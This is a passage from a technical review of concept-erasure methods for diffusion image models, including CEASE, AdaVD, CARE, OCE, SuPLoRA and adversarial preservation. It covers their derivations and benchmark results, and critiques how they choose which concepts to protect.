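Removal requests rarely arrive all at once, and small shifts outside the protected space add up over successive edits. When Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities one at a time with SPEED, the FID on MS-COCO captions reached 107. They write each edit as $\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$, where $\beta_i$ determines which embeddings trigger the edit and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which it pushes the output. The squared shift of an unlisted prompt then contains a term for every pair of edits, so the interference can grow with the square of their number. Their method, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED. The first keeps the shared anchor ("person") fixed, because otherwise every edit can disturb it again. The second, applied when the program detects interference,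 makes a new edit push at right angles to the main directions of all earlier ones. Together they reduced the FID to 46, and fixing the anchor alone reduced it to 49. With both constraints, retained accuracy rose from 54.4% to 65.9%, compared with 70.6% for the unedited model, but erased accuracy also rose, from 0.3% to 3.5%. For styles, CEASE had an FID of 50 on the captions, 73% lower than SPEED's 189. Wu and colleagues present this as the improvement over the strongest earlier method, but Sculpting Memory, a fine-tuning method designed for successive requests, scored 42.5 on the same captions, although it preserved the listed styles much less well.

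## Removing only what the target does not share with other concepts

A null-space constraint limits which weight changes are allowed, then uses the remaining freedom to send the target all the way to its anchor. A different group of methods limits what the edit takes away from the target. They treat the target's representation $t$ as a sum of two parts:

$$t=t_{\text{shared}}+t_{\text{specific}} .$$

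Erasure should remove only the part of the target concept that is specific to it, because the part it shares with other concepts also occurs in ones worth keeping. After an ideal edit of this kind, "Snoopy" would lose everything specific to the character but still carry whatever makes a picture a cartoon.

In the two-dimensional example, with the target at $(1,0)$ and the retained concept at $(0.8,0.6)$, the specific part is the target's component along $(0.6,-0.8)$, which has length 0.6. The null-space edit had to produce the whole intended change through this component alone, which made the weight change 1.67 times as large. Removing only the specific part avoids that increase, but it leaves the target with a remainder of length 0.8 that points in the same direction as the retained concept.

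### AdaVD and its gate

AdaVD, the generation-time method described earlier, uses a plain projection and no split at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, encode the target's name and take the embedding of its last token, such as "gogh" for Van Gogh. They copy this embedding to every token position except the start token and compute the resulting value vector $t$ at each cross-attention layer. AdaVD then changes the value $v$ of each prompt token to

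$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{t\cdot v}{t\cdot t}\,t .$$

With $\delta=1$, this also removes whatever the target shares with other concepts. When there are several targets, AdaVD removes the component in the space they span.

Preservation depends on the gate $\delta$, which rises with the cosine similarity between the two values:

$$\delta=\frac{s}{1+e^{-p(\cos(t,v)-\epsilon)}},\qquad s=2,\; p=100,\; \epsilon=0.93 .$$

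With these settings, which Wang and colleagues use for characters, styles and celebrities alike, the gate works almost like a switch.

| Cosine similarity to the target | Gate $\delta$ |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | about $10^{-12}$ |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.76 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 |

Wang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.65 between "Mickey" and "Snoopy", which they call fairly strong. A plain projection would remove a component 65% as long as Mickey's own vector. With the gate, a token at that similarity loses almost nothing.

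The gate reaches 2 for the target itself, so AdaVD subtracts the component twice, and a value equal to $t$ becomes $-t$. Reversing the target's contribution instead of only deleting it probably helps explain the method's strong erasure of characters. When AdaVD erases Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for Snoopy falls from 28.51 to 20.28, while the FIDs for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators stay between 2.3 and 8.6. The adapter method SPM has the next-lowest FIDs, between 18 and 35 on the same subjects, and erases Snoopy less thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 23.89.

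AdaVD erases painters less convincingly. It lowers the CLIP score for Monet only from 29.02 to 26.30. Concept Ablation lowers it to 24.53, but with FIDs above 130 for the other painters.

Wang and colleagues also visualise the component that AdaVD subtracts. It resembles the target for target prompts and has no recognisable pattern for non-target prompts. They take this as a sign that the method has isolated the target's meaning. However, a gate that suppresses the subtraction for non-target prompts would also leave no recognisable pattern, whatever direction the method was subtracting.

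### Deriving CARE

Upman and colleagues keep AdaVD's gate and replace the direction. Their method, CARE, records the values $r_1,\dots,r_M$ of a small bank of retained concepts, six by default, at the same layer and token position as the target's value. A good direction $w$ for erasure should respond to the target and hardly respond to anything in the bank. One way to write that requirement is

$$\min_w\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m\cdot w)^2+\gamma\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\cdot w=1 .$$

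Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Sigma w=\mu t$ for some number $\mu$, so $w$ points along

$$d=\Sigma^{-1}t,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}r_mr_m^{\top}+\gamma I .$$

This is CARE's direction, which Upman and colleagues compare to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for finding the direction that best separates two groups. They call $\Sigma$ a covariance, but a true covariance would first subtract the bank's average. Leaving the average in is useful here because it is the clearest example of what the retained concepts share.

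The new value is then

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d,$$

with the gate still computed from the similarity between $v$ and the original $t$.

To see what $\Sigma^{-1}$ does, split $t$ along the eigenvectors of the bank's part of $\Sigma$. CARE divides the component along each eigenvector by $\lambda_i+\gamma$, where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the retained concepts use that direction. Heavily used directions shrink, and directions that no retained concept uses are divided only by $\gamma$. The shrinkage parameter $\gamma$ thus sets how sharply CARE separates the two parts, and its extremes give two familiar operations:

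- As $\gamma\to\infty$, the bank no longer matters, $d$ points along $t$ and CARE becomes AdaVD.
- As $\gamma\to0$, the unused directions dominate and $d$ points along $t^{\perp}$, the part of the target at right angles to the whole bank. Any value in the space that the bank spans then has $d\cdot v=0$ and stays exactly as it was. This limit requires the target to have such a part.

In the running example, now with one retained concept in the bank and the gate fixed at 1, the target and the retained concept lose components of these lengths:

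| $\gamma$ | Direction removed | Lost by the target | Lost by the retained concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ (AdaVD's direction) | $(1,\;0)$ | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | $(0.87,\;-0.49)$ | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | $(0.76,\;-0.65)$ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 0 | $(0.6,\;-0.8)$ | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The last direction is the one the null-space constraint allowed. Both approaches find it, but CARE only subtracts the component that the prompt's value already has along that direction.

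Upman and colleagues' method adds little computation because a standard identity reduces the inverse of $\Sigma$ to the inverse of an $M\times M$ matrix. It takes 1.2 seconds of preparation and 0.7% more time per image than AdaVD.

### How much CARE improves on AdaVD

CARE usually erases more strongly than AdaVD and changes other concepts less. Each FID in this table is an average over the five other subjects tested with Snoopy, or the four tested with each painter or celebrity.

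| Target | CLIP score, unedited | AdaVD | CARE | Average FID, AdaVD | Average FID, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.51 | 20.28 | 19.42 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Van Gogh | 29.21 | 24.87 | 23.63 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Picasso | 29.06 | 26.99 | 26.99 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Monet | 29.02 | 26.30 | 24.58 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.77 | 20.67 | 18.42 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 27.70 | 19.87 | 17.73 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
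| Melania Trump | 29.80 | 23.28 | 21.90 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Two individual concepts fare slightly worse with CARE. After Van Gogh is removed, Andy Warhol's FID is 8.59 instead of 8.36. After Melania Trump is removed, Anne Hathaway's FID is 6.85 instead of 6.52.

CARE's clearest loss to AdaVD comes when it erases several characters together. With Snoopy and Mickey Mouse as joint targets, CARE lowers Mickey's CLIP score from 26.57 to 22.55, while AdaVD lowers it to 19.93. When SpongeBob is added as a third target, Mickey's score with CARE is 22.56, but SpongeBob's falls to 18.40, lower than with AdaVD (20.34). Upman and colleagues present the weaker erasure as an intended trade-off in favour of preservation. They never erase Mickey alone, so it is unclear whether he is hard to erase even as a single target or whether the joint subtraction interferes with his removal.

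Another weakness of the comparison is that Upman and colleagues ran only CARE themselves and copied the results for AdaVD and every other competitor from AdaVD's own evaluation. Differences in code or software versions could account for part of a gap of one or two FID points. An ablation on a smaller set of prompts appears to include a fresh run of AdaVD. In it, CARE lowers Tom Cruise's FID from 11.72 to 6.53 when Bruce Lee is erased, which supports the main result. CARE's advantage in erasure is smaller than in the main table, at 1.8 points instead of 2.3 for Bruce Lee and 0.7 instead of 1.4 for Melania Trump.

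One set of figures in the appendix is hard to explain. After CARE erases Snoopy, the CLIP score for SpongeBob drops from 27.30 to 22.74, which would normally mean that SpongeBob had largely disappeared, yet his FID is only 7.42. MACE lowers his CLIP score slightly less, to 23.33, but his FID is 112. When CARE erases Mickey as well, SpongeBob's CLIP score returns to 27.24. Some of these numbers are probably wrong, and if the FIDs are wrong, the main comparison for Snoopy is affected.

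### The gate or the direction

AdaVD and CARE have far lower FIDs than the trained and closed-form methods, but the results for Snoopy suggest that CARE's corrected direction accounts for little of the difference. When Snoopy is erased, the average FID over the five other subjects is 25.9 with SPM, 5.7 with AdaVD and 4.8 with CARE. AdaVD, which uses the raw target direction, therefore achieves about 96% of the reduction from SPM to CARE.

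The gate is the most likely cause, because the picture does not change at all when the gate is closed for every token. Wang and colleagues also show pictures of Mickey generated with lower thresholds after Snoopy's removal. At a threshold of 0.6, below Mickey's similarity of 0.65, the pictures change visibly, and they change more with $s=2$ than with $s=1$.

SAFREE, which also works during generation, offers indirect support. It projects text embeddings away from the target and uses a different rule to control the strength of removal. When Wang and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the FIDs for four other painters were 128 to 134 with SAFREE and 3 to 8 with AdaVD. Orthogonal projection evidently does not guarantee preservation, although SAFREE differs from AdaVD in several other ways.

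Neither evaluation includes a run with the gate fixed at 1, which would test the two directions on their own. In the running example, such a run would reduce the retained concept's loss from 0.80 to 0.41 at the setting CARE uses for characters. With the gate on, the direction can affect only tokens similar enough to the target to open it. CARE's average FID is 40% lower than AdaVD's for Bruce Lee and 16% lower for Snoopy, which fits this account if names of people open the gate for each other more often than names of cartoon characters do.

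### Rotating the weights

AdaVD and CARE leave the model's weights alone. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, build orthogonality into a weight edit instead. Closed-form methods usually add a change to a matrix, giving $W+\Delta$. Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) multiplies it:

$$W^*=PW,\qquad P^{\top}P=I .$$

The matrix $P$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves the length of every output $Wx$ and the angle between any two outputs. Sun and colleagues argue that the model's general ability to draw depends on this geometry, and that adding changes to the weights distorts the geometry. They tested this informally on the prompt "cat". Halving the weights hardly affected the picture, rotating each column separately ruined it, and rotating all columns together gave a clean picture of something else.

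OCE edits only the key matrices, and the attention a token receives depends on the dot product $q\cdot k$ of the image's query and the token's key. Applying $P$ to all the keys but not the queries changes these dot products, even though it preserves the angles between keys. Applying $P$ to the queries as well would cancel the edit. A retained concept is therefore safe only if $P$ leaves its key unchanged.

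An orthogonal matrix also can't always satisfy both demands. To send the target's key $Wc$ to the anchor's key $Wa$ while fixing the retained key $Wp$, it needs

$$\|Wc\|=\|Wa\|\quad\text{and}\quad Wc\cdot Wp=Wa\cdot Wp .$$

So the anchor must overlap with the retained concept exactly as much as the target did. In the running example, the only matrix besides the identity that fixes $(0.8,0.6)$ is the reflection about the line through that point and the origin, which sends the target from $(1,0)$ to $(0.28,0.96)$. CARE gives the same result with $\gamma=0$ and a fully open gate of 2. Both methods keep the part of the target that is shared with the retained concept and reverse the part that is specific to the target.

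OCE therefore uses a compromise. In its simpler version, it puts the current keys of the targets and retained concepts in a matrix $A$ and the desired keys in a matrix $B$, then minimises $\|PA-B\|^2$. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solution is $P=UV^{\top}$, where $BA^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is a singular value decomposition.

With many targets, the individual matches conflict, so the full version works with whole subspaces. Let $\Pi_t$ and $\Pi_a$ project onto the spaces spanned by the targets' keys and the anchors' keys. OCE applies the same solution to

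$$M=-\lambda_e(I-\Pi_a)\Pi_t+W(\lambda_0K_0+\lambda_rC_nC_n^{\top})W^{\top}.$$

The first term moves the targets away from the part they do not share with the anchors. The second is an ordinary preservation term. $K_0$ summarises the token embeddings of 30,000 MS-COCO captions, and $C_n$ holds a list of neighbouring concepts.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test in which Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, and varied the two preservation weights.

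| Method | Erased accuracy | Retained accuracy | FID on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% | 0 |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 28.1 |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 20.9 |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 18.4 |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.3 |
| OCE without the captions term | 6.7% | 94.3% | 22.8 |
| OCE with $\lambda_r=1$ instead of 3 | 1.8% | 89.6% | 18.6 |

OCE does slightly better than SPEED on every measure, but the last two rows show that it still depends on penalties. Dropping the captions term raises the FID by more than four points, and reducing the weight on neighbours lowers retained accuracy by almost five points, although the edit remains exactly orthogonal in both cases. As in Li and colleagues' test, retained accuracy covers only celebrities on the retain list. Sun and colleagues do not test an additive edit of the same key matrices with the same penalties, so how much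 of the improvement comes from rotation is unknown.

Two teams got conflicting results for UCE, which is a reason for caution about all comparisons on this test. Li and colleagues found that UCE removed all 100 targets but kept only 21% of the other celebrities recognisable. Sun and colleagues found that it failed to remove more than half of the targets and kept 77% of the other celebrities recognisable. Both teams report using the default settings, so UCE's apparent failure to preserve other celebrities may depend on the version of its code.

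OCE erases ordinary objects more thoroughly than UCE and SPEED. Averaged over ten classes such as airplanes and cats, it leaves the target recognisable in 2.7% of pictures, compared with 13.5% for UCE and 12.8% for SPEED. All three leave the other nine classes recognisable in over 98% of pictures, almost the same as the unedited model, so the test is too easy to separate them on preservation. For painters, Sun and colleagues measure preservation only on everyday captions. OCE has the lowest FID after Van Gogh is removed (7.15), but Concept Ablation has a lower FID than OCE after Picasso is removed (7.40 against 8.57).

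CURE (2025) is a related method that also uses orthogonal projections to filter out a target. Sun and colleagues class it with AdaVD as an intervention during generation. For a fixed projection $\Pi$ of the text embeddings, however, the difference between changing features and changing weights is only one of bookkeeping, because

$$W(\Pi c)=(W\Pi)c .$$

Multiplying the matrix once has the same effect as projecting every embedding. AdaVD can't be built into the weights this way because its gate depends on the prompt. A fixed projection has no such gate, so only its direction protects other concepts. Sun and colleagues did not test CURE, so their results don't show how well it preserves other concepts.

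### Protecting a broader category

Erasing many members of a category can also damage a model's ability to draw the category in general. Tu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing an ordinary person as they erased more celebrities. Their method, SuPLoRA, protects the broader category, which they call a supertype. They group similar targets by their CLIP embeddings and use a language model to name each group. Nine species, including the macaw, the jay and the bald eagle, fall under "bird", and all 30 targeted celebrities fall under "person".

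Each group gets one low-rank adapter, which adds $AB$ to a key or value matrix. The rows of $B$ determine which input directions affect the adapter's output, and $A$ determines what that output is. SuPLoRA sets up $B$ in three steps.

1. It collects embeddings of descriptions of the supertype and finds their main directions by singular value decomposition.
2. It chooses five directions at right angles to those and uses them as the rows of $B$.
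3. It freezes $B$ and trains only $A$ to erase the group's members.

For any embedding $h$ in the protected directions, $Bh=0$, so $ABh=0$ however training changes $A$. Tu and colleagues also show that a gradient step on $A$ changes the full matrix by $\Delta W\,B^{\top}B$, where $\Delta W$ is the step ordinary fine-tuning would have taken, so freezing $B$ confines each step to the chosen directions.

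SuPLoRA protects the supertype "bird" but not particular kinds of bird. A toucan's embedding has components outside the protected directions, and $A$ can act on those. The guarantee for the supertype also weakens in the final step, which merges all the adapters into one set of weights by least squares. Like other preservation terms, this merge is a compromise, here between matching the adapters' outputs on erased concepts and matching the original model's outputs on general ones.

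In the main test, Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for sexual content at once.

| Measure | MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Erased accuracy, celebrities | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Erased accuracy, objects | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Retained accuracy, celebrities | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Retained accuracy, objects | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| CLIP score for supertypes | 25.51 | 26.09 |

Before the edit, a classifier recognised the chosen objects in about 97% of pictures. Even with SuPLoRA, a third of the retained objects are therefore no longer recognisable, although the model can still generate the supertypes. Erasing a second group of targets also lowers the accuracy for retained objects. With SuPLoRA, this accuracy was 82.5% after erasing 20 objects and 73.9% after also erasing 20 celebrities. With MACE, it fell from 79.9% to 59.1%.

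An ablation suggests that the carefully chosen directions do little to preserve supertypes. An ordinary adapter, with both matrices trained, gives a CLIP score of 25.19 for supertypes. Freezing $B$ at random values raises this to 26.08, and SuPLoRA's construction raises it to 26.21. The last gain is probably small because a random $B$ is already nearly orthogonal to "bird". Five random directions in a 768-dimensional space contain on average 5/768 of an embedding's squared length, or about 8% of its length. The construction matters more for retained celebrities, where it accounts for about half of the four-point gain over the ordinary adapter.

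### Two people's faces

Faces are the hardest case for all these methods, because most of what a model uses to draw one person it also uses to draw another. Suppose two celebrities each have a value vector of length one, with a component of 0.9 along a generic face. Only a component of about 0.44 is specific to each person. If those specific parts are orthogonal, the overlap between the two vectors is $0.9^2=0.81$. Removing the first person's raw direction without a gate would take a component of 0.81 from the second person's vector, while a perfect split would take nothing.

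Now suppose the specific parts also resemble each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, perhaps because the two women have a similar age, hairstyle and setting in most photographs. The overlap rises to about 0.91. The split still removes 0.22 from the second person, because the bank covers only the generic face and not the other features these two people share. If the similarity between the specific parts exceeds about 0.63, the whole vectors pass AdaVD's threshold of 0.93 and the gate also begins to open fully.

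Adding the second person to the bank would protect her, but the method could then remove less of the target. Upman and colleagues found that a bank of concepts closely related to the target weakened erasure.

Melania Trump, their example of a target entangled with other faces, is also the celebrity CARE erases least. Her CLIP score drops by 7.9 points, compared with 12.4 for Bruce Lee. MACE erases her more, to a score of 20.71, but its FIDs for the four other celebrities are all above 69. Entanglement may not be the only reason for CARE's weaker result. AdaVD represents a target by the last token of its name, here "Trump", which the model must also associate with someone else. If CARE does the same, part of the difficulty may come from the name rather than the face.

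There is little evidence that this removal harms images of Anne Hathaway. Her FID is 0.33 higher with CARE than the figure copied for AdaVD, but in the smaller ablation it is lower, at 5.09 against 6.93. Her CLIP score is 31.95 after either edit and 31.96 before, so the pictures still match her name. Neither measure tests identity closely. FID relies on a network trained to recognise objects, and a CLIP score can stay high for a picture that merely resembles her. A celebrity detector, which Sun and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both use, would test more directly whether the edited model still draws the right person.

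## Choosing which concepts to protect

Penalties, null-space constraints and CARE's bank all depend on a list that someone has to draw up. No list can name everything a text-to-image model can draw, so a retain set of a few dozen or a few thousand entries has to stand in for the rest. Let $\theta(R)$ be the weights after an edit with retain set $R$, and let $q$ be the distribution of prompts that people will later write. The best list of at most $m$ entries then solves

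$$\min_{|R|\le m}\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\,D\big(f_{\theta(R)}(p),\,f_{\theta_0}(p)\big).$$

Nobody solves this directly, because testing a list means editing the model and generating new pictures, there are far too many possible lists, and $q$ is unknown. Researchers use simpler rules instead.

| Rule | Example | Does the list depend on the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral prompt | The empty prompt in SPEED's nudity test | No |
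| General captions | MS-COCO captions in MACE and OCE | No |
| Random concepts | One of the banks tested with CARE | No |
| Well-known members of a category | SPEED's starting lists of characters and artists | Only on its category |
| Near neighbours | The related prompts in one version of TILDE | Yes |
| Concepts that a trial edit changes most | SPEED's list after filtering | Yes |
| Concepts found by adversarial search | Adversarial preservation | Yes, and it changes during training |

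Lists chosen without considering the target are easy to reuse, but they can include concepts that erasure would not have changed. In the running example, where the target is $(1,0)$, the simplest edit does not move a concept at $(0,1)$. Adding that concept to UCE's least squares as the only retained concept gives the same edit. Protecting an unchanged concept has no effect in fine-tuning either, because a matching loss has no gradient for a concept whose predictions have not changed.

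General captions are still useful. In OCE's ablation, they mainly protected everyday pictures, while a list of neighbours mainly protected other celebrities.

### Which concepts an edit damages

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) measured which concepts are harmed most when fine-tuning erases a target concept, in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*. They generated 200 pictures of each concept before and after the edit and compared the CLIP scores. Erasing nudity most harmed "naked", "men", "women" and "person", and had almost no effect on "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Erasing "garbage truck" harmed "boat", "car" and "bus" but not "women". Scores for two neutral prompts, "a photo" and the empty prompt, hardly changed in either case, so they are poor stand-ins for the concepts at risk.

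When the erased concept was "garbage truck", protecting "road" preserved other concepts better than protecting the empty prompt. When it was nudity, protecting "person" also worked much better than protecting a neutral prompt.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the same researchers (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the damage spreads. They built a test set, NetFive, from 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main class, such as the English springer, and four related ones, such as the Clumber spaniel and the border collie. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of each class, and counted how often the right class was among an ImageNet classifier's top five predictions.

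Erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing "English springer" reduced that class's score to zero and clearly lowered the scores of the other dog classes, while scores for most classes in the other groups stayed about the same. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on most of the 25 classes. Bui and colleagues found the same pattern with every anchor they used, and also on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

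Within a neighbourhood, erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity therefore can't predict the damage exactly, although it may still identify roughly the right neighbourhood.

Two exceptions, "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe", lost accuracy whatever the target was. The unedited model drew them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile classes were "bell cote" and "projector". A list of near neighbours would miss such concepts, so it may be worth adding those that the unedited model draws unreliably.

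The fragile classes also suggest that edits affect more classes than the scores show, because a class that starts near 100% can lose some quality and still stay in the classifier's top five. A class that starts at 60% has no such margin. NetFive also has few concepts between close relatives and entirely different kinds of thing, so it can't show where a neighbourhood ends.

It is also unclear whether the finding extends to erasing several targets at once. In the 2024 paper, Bui and colleagues used ESD to erase five Imagenette classes together. Imagenette is the set of ten dissimilar objects also used in the UCE tests. Top-five accuracy on the other five classes fell from 97.6% to 56.1%. The two set-ups differ in more than the number of targets, but protecting only close neighbours looks inadequate for an edit of that size.

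### Searching for damage during training

Adversarial preservation, the method in the 2024 paper, chooses a new concept to protect at every training step. In the notation used earlier, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{c_a\in\mathcal R}\ \|\epsilon_\theta(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_a)\|^2 .$$

The first term is the erasure loss, with a neutral anchor $a$. The second is the usual matching loss, applied to the concept $c_a$ in the pool $\mathcal R$ that has changed most.

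1. The program gives every word in the pool a weight and forms a mixture of their embeddings. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax keeps the mixture close to a single word while still allowing gradients to pass through it.
2. It adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to increase the difference between the edited and original models' predictions. By default it does this twice.
3. It freezes the resulting mixture as $c_a$ and updates the network against both losses.

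Bui and colleagues first tried adjusting the embedding without limiting it to a pool of words. Starting from "garbage truck", the search soon reached an embedding that produced only a background in the truck's colours. Restricting the search to real words kept the results meaningful.

The pool comes from the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words. To save computation, the program keeps only the 100 words whose embeddings are most similar to the target's, or 50 for nudity. Training takes less than an hour on an A100 for most targets and less than six hours for nudity.

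In their main test, Bui and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes at once, for four different sets of five. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and 500 pictures per class.

| Method | Erased accuracy | Retained accuracy | Retained accuracy, top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.0% | 78.0% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 4.5% | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 23.4% | 49.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 1.6% | 44.2% | 66.5% |
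| Adversarial preservation | 1.4% | 55.2% | 79.9% |

At nearly the same level of erasure, adversarial preservation keeps the other classes recognisable 11 points more often than Concept Ablation. Retained accuracy varied by about ten points between the four choices, but for top-five accuracy the gap between the methods is larger than the variation between choices. The methods also differ in their erasure losses and anchors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the search. The garbage-truck experiment does isolate it, and the search damaged other concepts less than protecting "road", "lexus" or the empty prompt throughout.

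A longer search didn't help. Increasing the search from two steps to four left retained accuracy at 63.8%, and eight steps lowered it to 54.1%. (These runs start from a higher figure than the one in the table, probably because they cover one choice of classes.) If the benefit came from finding the single worst-hit concept, a longer search should have increased it. Bui and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a longer search may keep returning to the same few extreme mixtures and leave more ordinary concepts unprotected.

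Increasing the pool from 20 words to 100 barely changed retained accuracy, which went from 63.3% to 63.8%. Changing the vocabulary had a larger effect. Drawing the pool from CLIP's 49,408 tokens, after removing meaningless ones, raised retained accuracy to 69.2%, but also raised erased accuracy from 1.3% to 2.1%.

This is unsurprising given the published word lists. The 50 words nearest to "French horn" include "musical" and "instrument", but also "afternoon", "borrow" and "yeah". They include no other brass or woodwind instrument. The list for the painter Kelly McKernan begins with "voice", "between" and "put" and contains no artists, so the search can only protect other painters through words like these.

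The results for styles are correspondingly modest. When the targets were artists, adversarial preservation erased them most strongly by CLIP score (21.57, against 23.56 for ESD), but it changed pictures in other artists' styles about as much as ESD did (LPIPS of 0.47, against 0.49). UCE changed them less, with an LPIPS of 0.40.

### SPEED's prior-shift score

SPEED selects the concepts to protect once, before the edit. It starts from a broad list of concepts in the target's category. For characters, Li and colleagues collected names from Wikipedia category pages and kept those with at least 500,000 page views between 2020 and 2023. For artists, they reused a list from UCE. SPEED then shortens the list to leave more dimensions free for the edit.

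SPEED first computes a trial edit that erases the target with no preservation term. The prior shift of a concept $p$ is the squared distance that this edit moves the output for $p$, $\|\Delta_{\text{erase}}\,p\|^2$. SPEED keeps the concepts whose prior shift is above the average for the list.

Li and colleagues describe the score as consistent with the model, since it comes from the model's own weights. With a single target, however, it simplifies. If $c$ is the target and $b$ the intended change, then

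$$\Delta_{\text{erase}}=\frac{b\,c^{\top}}{1+\|c\|^2},\qquad \|\Delta_{\text{erase}}\,p\|^2=\frac{\|b\|^2}{(1+\|c\|^2)^2}\,(c\cdot p)^2 .$$

The fraction is the same for every $p$, so the ranking depends only on the squared dot product of the two text embeddings. With one target, the concepts most affected by the edit are therefore roughly those nearest to the target, and the layer's weights don't affect the choice. With several targets, the shifts can add up or cancel, and the weights then affect which concepts are chosen.

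SPEED keeps the concepts that score above the average, so the cut-off depends on how many distant concepts are on the starting list. Suppose four candidates have dot products of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 with a target of length one. Without the common factor, their scores are 0.81, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01. The average is 0.405, so SPEED keeps the first two. Adding ten more concepts with a dot product of 0.1 lowers the average to about 0.12, and SPEED then keeps the third candidate too.

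The score also measures damage from a trial edit that SPEED never applies. In the running example, the trial edit leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, so the filter drops that concept. But once $(0.8,0.6)$ is protected, the only permitted edit is $b\,(1,-1.33)$, which moves $(0,1)$ by 1.33 times the intended change. With 768 dimensions, there is usually far more freedom in choosing the edit, but a similar side effect can occur. Adversarial preservation could detect it if the affected concept is in its pool, because the method measures the damage again at every step.

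### Adding variations on the protected concepts

After filtering, SPEED adds variations on the concepts that remain. Random changes to an embedding often produce one that corresponds to no sensible picture, and protecting such points wastes dimensions. SPEED instead moves the embedding along directions that the weight matrix nearly ignores:

$$p'=p+\varepsilon P_{\min},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $P_{\min}$ projects it onto the $r$ directions with the smallest singular values. The layer's output for $p'$ is then almost the same as for $p$. SPEED makes ten variations of each concept, applies the filter to them again and adds the survivors to the list.

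By default, $r=1$, so every variation has the form $p+\alpha u$, with the same direction $u$ and a random number $\alpha$. An edit that doesn't change the output for either $p$ or $p+\alpha u$ must satisfy $\Delta u=0$. Under an exact constraint, this is the only condition the variations add, however many the program makes. The original matrix maps $u$ to nearly zero, and the edited matrix must map it to the same output.

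The ablation on Van Gogh adds the components one by one. The unedited model's CLIP score for Van Gogh is 28.75.

| Version of SPEED | CLIP score for Van Gogh (lower is better) | Average FID for four other painters (lower is better) | FID on MS-COCO captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space constraint with the full list | 27.20 | 50.4 | 26.3 |
| Also protecting the start token and empty prompt | 27.20 | 48.2 | 25.0 |
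| Also filtering the list | 26.68 | 38.0 | 20.6 |
| Also adding random variations | 26.30 | 32.6 | 21.0 |
| Adding directed variations instead | 26.29 | 29.4 | 20.4 |

Filtering accounts for about half of the total improvement for the other painters, and it also strengthens erasure. Protecting fewer artists works better here because the shorter list leaves a more accurate null space.

Li and colleagues also tried filter thresholds above and below the average. A lower threshold kept more of the weakly affected artists and worsened both erasure and preservation. A higher one improved erasure but protected too few artists, so the other painters' FID rose again.

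The gain from the variations is harder to interpret. Random variations already provide more than 60% of it. If the random variations use standard normal noise in all 768 dimensions, each is about 28 units long, whereas a directed variation with $r=1$ is usually less than one unit long. Comparing the two would then test the size of the noise as well as its direction.

The number of variations also affects the results, which it should not do under an exact constraint. The FID for other painters improved from one variation to ten, then worsened from ten to twenty. The cut-off for small singular values could explain this. Ten near-copies of a concept can make the corresponding singular values up to eleven times as large, so fewer of them fall below the cut-off of 0.1 and SPEED protects more directions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from effectively lowering the cut-off, but Li and colleagues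 do not report a run that lowers the cut-off without adding variations.

### The choice of bank in CARE

CARE's ablation seems to contradict SPEED's preference for near neighbours. Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee with several banks of retained concepts and measured preservation on pictures of Tom Cruise. Each run used 15 prompt templates and one starting seed.

| Bank | CLIP score for Bruce Lee (lower is better) | FID for Tom Cruise (lower is better) |
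|---|---|---|
| None (AdaVD) | 18.95 | 11.72 |
| Related concepts | 22.88 | 9.98 |
| Disjoint concepts, six members (the default) | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| Two members | 17.96 | 6.13 |
| Eight members | 17.25 | 6.25 |
| Ten members | 17.34 | 5.83 |

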